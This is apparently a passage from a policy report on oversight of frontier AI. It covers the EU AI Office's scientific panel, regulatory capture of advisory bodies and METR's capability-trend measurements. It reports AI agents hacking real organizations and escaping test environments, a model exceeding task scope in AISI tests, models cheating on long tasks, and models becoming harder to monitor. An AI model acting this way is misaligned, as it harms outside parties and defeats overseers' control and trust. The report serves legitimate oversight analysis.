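Article 68 of the Act created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. The Commission took applications from June 16 to September 14, 2025, and appointed 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, had reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement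 powers began. The panel existed for only the last two months of that year.

The European Commission chooses the panel's members for renewable two-year terms under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It must include at least one national of each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway if a qualified person applies, and no more than three from any of them. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. According to the nationalities on the Commission's list, 11 members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep learning pioneer, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. Most members work in academia.

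During their term, panel members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare any other interest, including a close relative's, that might reasonably seem to compromise them. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

The ban does not cover past jobs or expressly cover a member whose employer has a contract with a developer. Some of the few organizations able to test frontier models do so by agreement with the developers. A stricter rule would have excluded many of the people who know most about these models. Public declarations are a reasonable compromise, provided someone outside the Commission reads them.

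The panel is more independent of AI companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research center supply the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

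### How an alert reaches the AI Office

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces Article 90.

Several panel members might suspect, for example, that a new model can help an amateur attack power grids. If they need the developer's documents, the rapporteur, a member whom the Commission has appointed to lead the task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

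An alert needs the votes of a majority of the panel's 60 members. It must identify the developer and set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office again has two weeks from when it receives all the information it asks for. It can close the alert, or it can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to act. Before doing any of these things, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the national governments. A rapporteur and two other panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

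Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents that the Commission obtains for the panel, and they must keep confidential information to themselves. At least 28 other members would therefore have to vote for an alert without reading the strongest evidence. The high threshold protects developers from an alert by a few alarmed experts, but it could also stop a well-founded warning.

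The Commission has not announced any alert. Its page about the panel, last updated on November 5, 2026, mentions none, and neither does its account of the panel's meeting on November 23. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation's publication requirement covers opinions and recommendations but does not expressly mention alerts.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the new powers came from accidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on July 31 that its models had hacked three other organizations during testing. The Commission was already in talks with both companies that day, according to Reuters (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), but it could not yet compel them to answer.

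The first reported use of the powers was in early September, when the Commission asked developers it did not name for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). She said they did not cover every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some.

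In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The clearest practical difference from AISI and CAISI so far is that a developer risks a fine if it gives the Commission incomplete answers, whereas an agency without legal powers could have asked again.

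The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and later contributed its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, including whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

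On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not publicly used its power to evaluate a model, so everything it is known to have learned under the Act about the accidents came from the companies' answers.

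### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both accidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because researchers could hardly experiment if every unfinished model had to meet the rules for a finished product.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organizations. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it is unclear how this limit applies to an escape from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

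Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the accidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A company could answer that Article 55 does not apply to a model it never released. That answer would be weaker if the company had released the model or a closely related one that might behave the same way.

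The Commission would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it investigated how the companies assessed the risks of models they sell in Europe than if it tried to punish them for the tests. Timing may also cause a dispute, because the accidents happened before August 2, although the developers' duties had already applied for a year. A company could appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A ruling could take years.

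On October 9, the day of the panel's special meeting on rogue agents, Virkkunen said the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with them, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel had not published a view of its own, so Members of the European Parliament should treat her statement as the position of the official in charge of enforcement.

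### A regulator that also promotes AI

The AI Office has no separate legal identity. It is part of the Commission, which is also trying to build a European AI industry. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission added an enforcement team to the office in July as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. Virkkunen's portfolio includes both. The AI Office has also invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of publicly supported innovation centers.

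This could lead to leniency. The *New York Times* found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because other countries might not follow (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But most leading Western developers are American, and the Commission has less reason to protect them than to protect a European company such as Mistral. It fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week it announced the enforcement team. The conflict of interest would be most serious if the AI Office found a dangerous fault in a European model that the Commission had helped to promote.

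The code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, was an earlier test of the AI Office's independence. The office organized the drafting, and independent experts including Bengio wrote the text. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to Virkkunen that a draft made it optional to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. Large companies objected that the drafts went beyond the law.

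Under the final code of July 2025, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control, and consider fundamental rights when looking for others. This gave the members part of what they wanted. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not (Euronews (2026)). Its refusal shows that the companies did not get everything they wanted, but it does not show how much of what they wanted went into the drafts.

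### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026, according to the *New York Times*, which also reported that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. Its staff have to read developers' safety documents, follow up accidents and prepare for evaluations that could end in court. The newspaper found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

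Hiring is difficult for the AI Office because it competes with AI companies for staff. The EU pays its staff on fixed scales, so the office cannot raise an offer to outbid a developer for an engineer. The Commission also normally hires only EU citizens, which rules out many people with experience at American and British laboratories. The scientific panel partly makes up for this, because the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations under Article 92. But they have other jobs, and an adviser who works on one evaluation cannot replace a permanent team that knows a developer's earlier models.

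The staff shortage affects how far lawmakers can rely on the office's conclusions. An open letter to EU leaders, signed by two members of the European Parliament, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about evaluation results and computing power. Without that capacity, the Commission might not notice a false answer, even though it could punish a developer for giving one.

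### What the Commission must tell the European Parliament

Most of the reports the Act requires are about the Act itself. Under Article 112, the Commission must report to Parliament and the national governments on how well the Act is working. By August 2028 it must also assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. These reports could help Parliament amend the Act, but members will not learn from them whether a recently released model is dangerous.

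The rules require the AI Office to inform the AI Board about individual alerts and the measures it takes, but give Parliament no equivalent right. National governments may therefore learn that the panel has warned about a model when members of Parliament do not.

Two of Parliament's committees set up a joint working group to monitor how the Commission applies the Act. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, said after the hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Other members have proposed new rules on who is liable for damage caused by AI. The open letter asked the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. None of these demands would give Parliament a right to see the companies' answers or the results of an evaluation.

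Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission and call Virkkunen before a committee. Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry into alleged failures to apply EU law if a quarter of its members request one and the full Parliament agrees. STOA could commission a study of the AI Office's methods, but its researchers would have no special access to the office's files.

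## How each kind of body can be captured

The European Commission regulates AI companies while trying to attract their investment, and the British and American testing centers need those companies' consent to examine their unreleased models. Economists and political scientists have long studied how such ties affect public bodies. Most of their work concerns regulators that can license or punish a company, so only part of it applies to advisers.

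### What a company can gain

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The article became the standard source for the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler thought an industry with political power would rather have the government keep out new competitors than pay it a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new competitors to share it.

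One of Stigler's examples was trucking, which by 1930 was taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with trains. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were higher where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

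If Stigler is right, companies will try hardest to influence the bodies with the most power over them. POST cannot keep any product off the market, so a developer has little reason to spend money on influencing it. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and CAISI would become a much more valuable target if Congress let it block releases. Even a body that only runs voluntary tests is worth influencing, because a developer can tell customers and legislators that government experts have examined its model.

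The theory is less helpful for judging a particular bill, because it can accommodate audit rules that favor either large or small firms. If Stigler is right, large AI developers would probably favor expensive audits that small rivals could not afford. But he also expected politics to favor an industry's smaller firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would require audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which seems to contradict the first prediction but fits the second. The audit rule alone therefore cannot show whether the industry shaped the bill.

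### A shared outlook

Companies can also influence a public body without offering it anything. James Kwak, a legal scholar, calls this "cultural capture". He developed the idea to explain why US financial regulators came to believe, before the 2008 crisis, that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially.

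AI testers are exposed to all three influences. Christiano and Leung once worked for OpenAI, and Burns for Anthropic. The companies pay better than governments and own the models testers most want to study. The field is also small, so many testers probably know the people whose work they check.

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) accepted that cultural capture is hard to prove, because any regulatory decision has several possible causes. A former OpenAI employee who judges a model safe may be relying on her old colleagues' assumptions, on good evidence or on both. One way to find out would be to compare how reviewers with and without an industry background judge the same test results. Agreement between CAISI and AISI is less informative, because both recruit from the same few companies.

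### What counts as evidence of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

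Carpenter and Moss would require a critic who alleges capture to provide three kinds of evidence. The critic should say what policy would serve the public interest, specifically enough that someone could refute it. The critic should then show that policy moved away from this and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused a significant part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited isn't enough, because almost any policy benefits somebody. For instance, American developers were no doubt pleased when CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed their models, but they would have been just as pleased if the finding was entirely correct.

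This standard will miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit. It excludes an adviser who absorbs an industry's outlook without any company trying to make that happen. None of the suspicions about industry influence on CAISI, AISI or OPECST meets it, because nobody has shown that a company deliberately changed a finding.

The same tests work for political capture if the government of the day is substituted for the industry. An agency's own earlier practice can serve as the standard of comparison. If *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources are right about the halt to CAISI's public reviews, the halt was a deliberate shift with a known cause, although it affected CAISI's freedom to publish and not the content of its findings.

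Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a new agency, and weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. They think critics too often treat weak capture as a reason for abolition. A CAISI that publishes only its tests of Chinese models still gives Congress useful information, so a legal duty to publish would be a better remedy than closing it.

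### Bimber's argument

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, a 1996 study of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Bimber explains experts' behavior by their position in government. He argues that advisers who serve many rival politicians survive by being neutral, while those who serve a single executive are drawn toward its views.

The first premise is that experts need politicians' support and adjust their behavior to keep it. All the bodies in this comparison depend on politicians for money or authority, but good behavior does not guarantee support. Denmark's research minister called the Board of Technology's competence undisputed while abolishing it, and the cut that threatened GAO's technology team in 2025 was unrelated to the team's studies. Burns lost his job at CAISI after four days, too soon to have published much that anyone might object to.

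The second is that power over a legislature's experts is divided among parties, committees and chambers, and the minority may soon be the majority. This was true of OTA for most of its life. It is less true of POST, since one party usually controls the Commons, but POST has outlived several changes of government. The bigger problem, seen at OPECST, is that rivalry between parties does little to protect an office from an outlook most parties share, such as support for nuclear power in France or, in the United States, a wish to stay ahead of China in AI.

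The third premise, that rivalry makes neutrality the safest strategy, is the most disputed. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions on policy. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes this finding but argues that neutrality also left OTA without a constituency to defend it in 1995, and suggests that OTA might have survived by siding with one party. This is doubtful, because OTA would most likely have sided with the Democrats, who controlled the House for almost all of OTA's existence and lost it just before OTA closed.

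Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) gives nearly the opposite account, in which OTA was known for "bold pronouncements" and was closed because of a political grudge. Each account fits part of OTA's history. The missile defense paper was bold and OTA became more cautious after it, but neither boldness nor caution was enough to save the office.

Bimber offers a better explanation, quoted in Cato Unbound. He thought OTA's part in lawmaking was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of Congress's other support agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, must by law estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve. Its estimates often annoy a bill's sponsors, but Congress would find it hard to work without them. The budget office can therefore stay neutral between the parties and still reach definite conclusions. A technology office might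 be safer if Congress's rules required its assessment before a vote on a major AI bill.

The objection that neutrality can leave advice without conclusions applies better to POST, which is not allowed to state conclusions of its own. That rule is stricter than neutrality requires, because Bimber's argument depends only on an adviser not favoring a party.

The last premise is that experts in the executive answer to a single superior, who can reward loyalty and punish dissent. This matters to legislators because the executive is often their only source of information, as Richardson points out in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (2019). Distrust of the executive was one reason Congress created OTA. In the 1972 debate, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

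CAISI's experience in 2026 supports this premise, but the Dutch Rathenau Instituut has repeatedly criticized policies of the government that funds it. A government may tolerate independent experts for decades because it finds them useful or because custom protects them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had such experts until 2025.

### The EPA's research office

The EPA enforces American pollution laws under an administrator whom the president appoints. Its Office of Research and Development was nevertheless largely shielded from the policy offices that political appointees ran, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Risks Integrity of EPA Science by Removing Research Office* (2025). Congress had also supported the agency's research through several laws. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026), explains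 that one of these laws created an outside Science Advisory Board and another reserved 15 percent of research funds for long-term work.

In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would move many of its research office's scientists into the departments that write regulations and the rest into a new unit inside the administrator's office. The unit opened that October, although Senate appropriators had tried to block the reorganization (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, 2025, *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*). The EPA planned to give the unit about 500 staff, a third of the old office's workforce.

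In March 2026 the unit's head, Maureen Gwinn, sent her staff a memo with new rules for approving research. Bogardus and Borst (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers*. Gwinn wrote that research should match the administration's priorities and have the support of "appropriate political leadership", so that there would be "no surprises". In June she confirmed to a House subcommittee that she had written the memo after talking to senior EPA leaders. According to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026), she also acknowledged some delays to research on subjects affected by executive orders, but said she would have to provide examples later.

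The nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists from January to early May 2026, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that rate the 2026 total would be about 180, slightly more than half the 2024 figure. The agency had also lost many researchers, so the drop does not prove that officials suppressed research.

Republicans on the committee defended the change. Babin, its chairman, argued that scientists who work alongside the people writing regulations can talk to them earlier and avoid duplicating work. The hearing briefing also cites earlier reports in which GAO and the National Academy of Sciences raised concerns about the old office's isolation from the rest of the agency. This is a good reason to move scientists closer to the regulators, but it is not a reason to require political support for a study.

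The EPA's rules apply at an earlier stage than the reported halt at CAISI. When officials reject a study before it begins, there are no findings that somebody could leak, as there would be if they stopped a finished report. The case also shows that putting an agency's work into law gives it limited protection. Congress had required the EPA to do research, but the administration still dissolved the office and decided which studies could go ahead. The House bill on CAISI has a similar weakness, since it would allow the center to publish its evaluations but not require it to.

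### Closure and silence

The table compares the main bodies. It leaves out the Rathenau Instituut and the closed offices in Denmark and Flanders.

| Body | Who appoints and removes the head | Who sets the budget | Who can stop publication | Where staff come from | Dependence on companies for access | Known pressure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Board with six members from each party | Congress | The board, for full assessments | Research staff, plus contractors from universities and industry | Did no testing; board could subpoena documents | Accusations of bias and a drive for cuts; closed in 1995 |
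| GAO technology team | President and Senate choose GAO's head; only Congress can remove them | Congress funds GAO, whose head funds the team | GAO itself; the requester can only delay release | Scientists and auditors | High for developers' own tests; legal right to agency records | House appropriators approved a cut of almost half in 2025; Congress did not adopt it |
| POST | Parliament's administration | Parliament | POST's own head | Permanent staff and doctoral students | Does no testing; uses published work and interviews | None known |
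| TAB | Institute that runs it under contract | Bundestag | Bundestag research committee | Research institutes | Does no testing; uses public information | None known |
| OPECST | Its 36 legislators | French parliament | Its members | Legislators and parliamentary staff | Does no testing; relies on witnesses | Accusations of closeness to the nuclear industry; office unchanged |
| CAISI | Commerce secretary and White House | Congress | Administration officials | Technical experts, some from developers | High for unreleased models | Director removed after four days; reported halt to public reviews |
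| AISI | Government | Government, with Parliament's approval | Ministers | Technical experts, some from developers | High for unreleased models | White House asked companies to withhold models; reversed after 17 days |
| AI Office | European Commission | Commission, within the EU budget | European Commission | EU officials and outside experts | Lower since August 2026, when it could compel access | Companies and legislators lobbied over the code of practice; compromise text |

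Legislatures tend to underfund or close an office they no longer value, while governments tend to redirect or silence an agency that causes them trouble. The difference comes from their powers. A divided legislature can rarely agree on orders to its analysts, but a majority can cut their budget. A minister or president can replace a manager or change an agency's tasks within days, but usually needs the legislature's help to end its funding.

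Closing an advisory body is much easier for outsiders to see than silencing one. Senators voted publicly on an amendment to save OTA, and Denmark's government received 106 responses when it consulted on ending its board, so supporters had a chance to object. But the public learned of the halt at CAISI from anonymous sources and of the EPA's new rules from leaked memos. Unlike closure, silencing can also mislead lawmakers, who may assume from the lack of a warning that the agency's testers found nothing serious.

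Outsiders can still look for signs of silencing by counting an agency's publications, as the nonprofit group did at the EPA, or by questioning officials in public. Gwinn, for example, admitted on the record what a leaked memo had said. But this depends on the agency's cooperation. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, was still pressing the EPA for answers (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her party will be able to issue subpoenas once it controls the House in January.

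An agency may lose influence merely because people suspect it is being silenced. Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* describes a hypothesis that committees call fewer witnesses from agencies, and more from think tanks and research organizations, when the president's party does not control Congress. If the hypothesis is correct, CAISI could lose part of its audience in 2027 even if its test results are sound.

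Silencing a body is usually easier to reverse than closing it. On the first day in office, a new president could tell CAISI to resume publishing, and the White House dropped its objection to British testing in less than three weeks. Congress has not reopened OTA in 31 years, even though the law that created it is still in force. However, an order to publish again will not bring back experts who have left. If the EPA withdrew its memo tomorrow, it could still need years to rebuild its research staff to its former size.

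Several cases do not fit this pattern. The administration closed the EPA's research office, an executive body, and redirected what was left. In Flanders the regional parliament closed its own institute, and the government took over much of the work and the money. Denmark's board lost its funding through an agreement among the parties in parliament, although it was not a parliamentary office. Executive agencies can be short of money too, as CAISI and the AI Office are, without anyone intending to punish them.

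AISI lost access because of a foreign government, which neither British ministers nor Parliament could overrule. An office can also lose some independence without any visible attack, as OTA may have done when it became more cautious after 1984. Its budget kept growing and it kept publishing reports, so a member of Congress would have had trouble noticing which subjects it had decided to avoid.

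## Speed and access to unreleased models

Even an adviser free of capture can fail a legislature by describing models that developers have already replaced. Critics often complain that legislative offices do this. How serious the problem is depends on how fast AI models improve and which parts of a study go out of date.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays experienced programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success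 from the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

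By October 2026, METR's fit for models released since 2023 showed the time horizon doubling about every 129 days, or 4.2 months (95 percent confidence interval, 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

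If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a study that takes T months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 23 during an 18-month assessment and 1.7 during a three-month briefing. With METR's doubling time of 129 days, the factors are 19 and 1.6.

| Advice | Time taken | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile | Range for doubling times of 158 to 104 days |
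|---|---|---|---|
| OTA's average full assessment | 24 months | 51 times | 25 to 130 |
| GAO's study of AI competitiveness | At least 19 months | 22 times | 13 to 47 |
| An 18-month assessment | 18 months | 19 times | 11 to 39 |
| POSTnote | 5 months | 2.3 times | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| A three-month briefing | 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| TAB's ChatGPT paper | 10 weeks | 1.5 times | 1.4 to 1.6 |
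| A two-week answer | 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 |

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and lists its time horizon as about 12 hours. If an office had begun an 18-month assessment with that model as its example, the trend would put the best models at about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks, by the end. Over a three-month briefing, the best models would have reached about 20 hours.

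### What the doubling time leaves out

The figure of 230 hours is an extrapolation. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. Models can also cheat on long tasks. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always mean the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

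The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change any single horizon by more than a factor of two in either direction. This is reassuring because the table depends only on the doubling time. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the bias this could cause remains untested.

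Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed an automatic test. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although those from the newest models came close.

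Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous. He looked at the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and compared estimates from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and he thinks the gap is growing. If he is right, advice about AI in ordinary office work goes out of date more slowly than the table implies. Advice on hacking risks probably goes out of date at closer to METR's rate, because an attacker can check immediately whether a break-in worked.

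The time horizon does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model that can work through a week-long programming task might be harmless at one company and disastrous at another, depending on its safeguards and what it can access.

### A sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The doubling time could shorten. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason before answering.

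In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

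This does not mean that models are improving seven times faster. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The omission is large. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small.

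OpenAI may also have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research almost at once. This would be a large jump but not necessarily a lasting change of pace. METR has since tried to explain why the loss broke its trend when two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer output.

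Lawmakers can reasonably plan on the horizon doubling about every four months, but it could double faster. If it doubled every 90 days, it would grow by a factor of 68 during an 18-month assessment.

### Advice that ages quickly and advice that lasts

An 18-month assessment can still be partly useful despite the factor of 19, because some parts go out of date more slowly than others. Test scores and comparisons between models go out of date first, sometimes before any new model appears. For example, METR originally reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 but corrected a statistical mistake within two weeks, so a member who quoted the first figure in mid-March would have been wrong.

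An explanation of how a risk arises usually stays accurate for longer. In May 2026 AISI published a paper on how people could lose the ability to monitor AI systems. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI had tested before release. On METR's trend, the time horizon would have roughly tripled in those seven months. The explanation from May still held, but some of the properties had weakened faster than AISI expected.

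Older studies show the same difference. Carter's 1984 paper for OTA argued that the Soviet Union could counter a space-based defense with faster-burning rockets or attacks on the satellites. Better lasers would have changed some of his numbers but would not have solved that problem. TAB's explanation of why ChatGPT's fluent answers were often false remained useful long after its comparison of models was obsolete.

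Legal advice can also stay relevant while models improve. In January 2026 a British minister did not name any power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and in November a Commons committee listed the same gap. The trend implies that the time horizon grew about fivefold between those dates.

| Part of a study | Example | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How well a model attacks browser software | A new version of the model, or a correction to the test |
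| Comparisons | How far Chinese models trail American ones | The next release by either side |
| How a risk arises | Why an agent might harm people outside its task | A new way of building or using models |
| Evidence of the risk | What testers would expect to see in a dangerous model | Models that can recognize or evade the test |
| Legal options | Who could delay a release | A new law or court ruling |

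Advice from legislative offices can remain useful after its details go out of date, which is the best reply to the criticism that these offices are too slow. A member deciding in 2027 whether a testing law should cover models used only inside companies needs to understand how such a model could cause harm and what a regulator could do about it. Most of an explanation written in 2025 could still help, even if every test score in it were obsolete.

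The reply has two weaknesses. First, some decisions, such as whether a particular model is safe to release next month, depend on facts that soon go out of date, so a legislature needs recent tests to make them. Second, the offices have often neglected the analysis of policy options, which should last longest. OTA often failed to analyze the options it listed, and TAB put little effort into options in its ChatGPT paper. An office that wants to use this defense should spend less time ranking models and more time working out what each law would do.

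### What testers learn before release

Executive agencies can study a model before its release. A developer's safety document describes the tests the developer chose to run and publish, but an outside tester can choose different ones, including tests with the safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. Nobody could have worked out that rate from Anthropic's documents, because it depended on AISI's setup. AISI also tests models from several developers, so it can notice a trend, such as the weakening of monitoring, that no single company's document would show.

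Access to a company's staff and internal records can reveal still more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Customers could not learn this from using the finished model.

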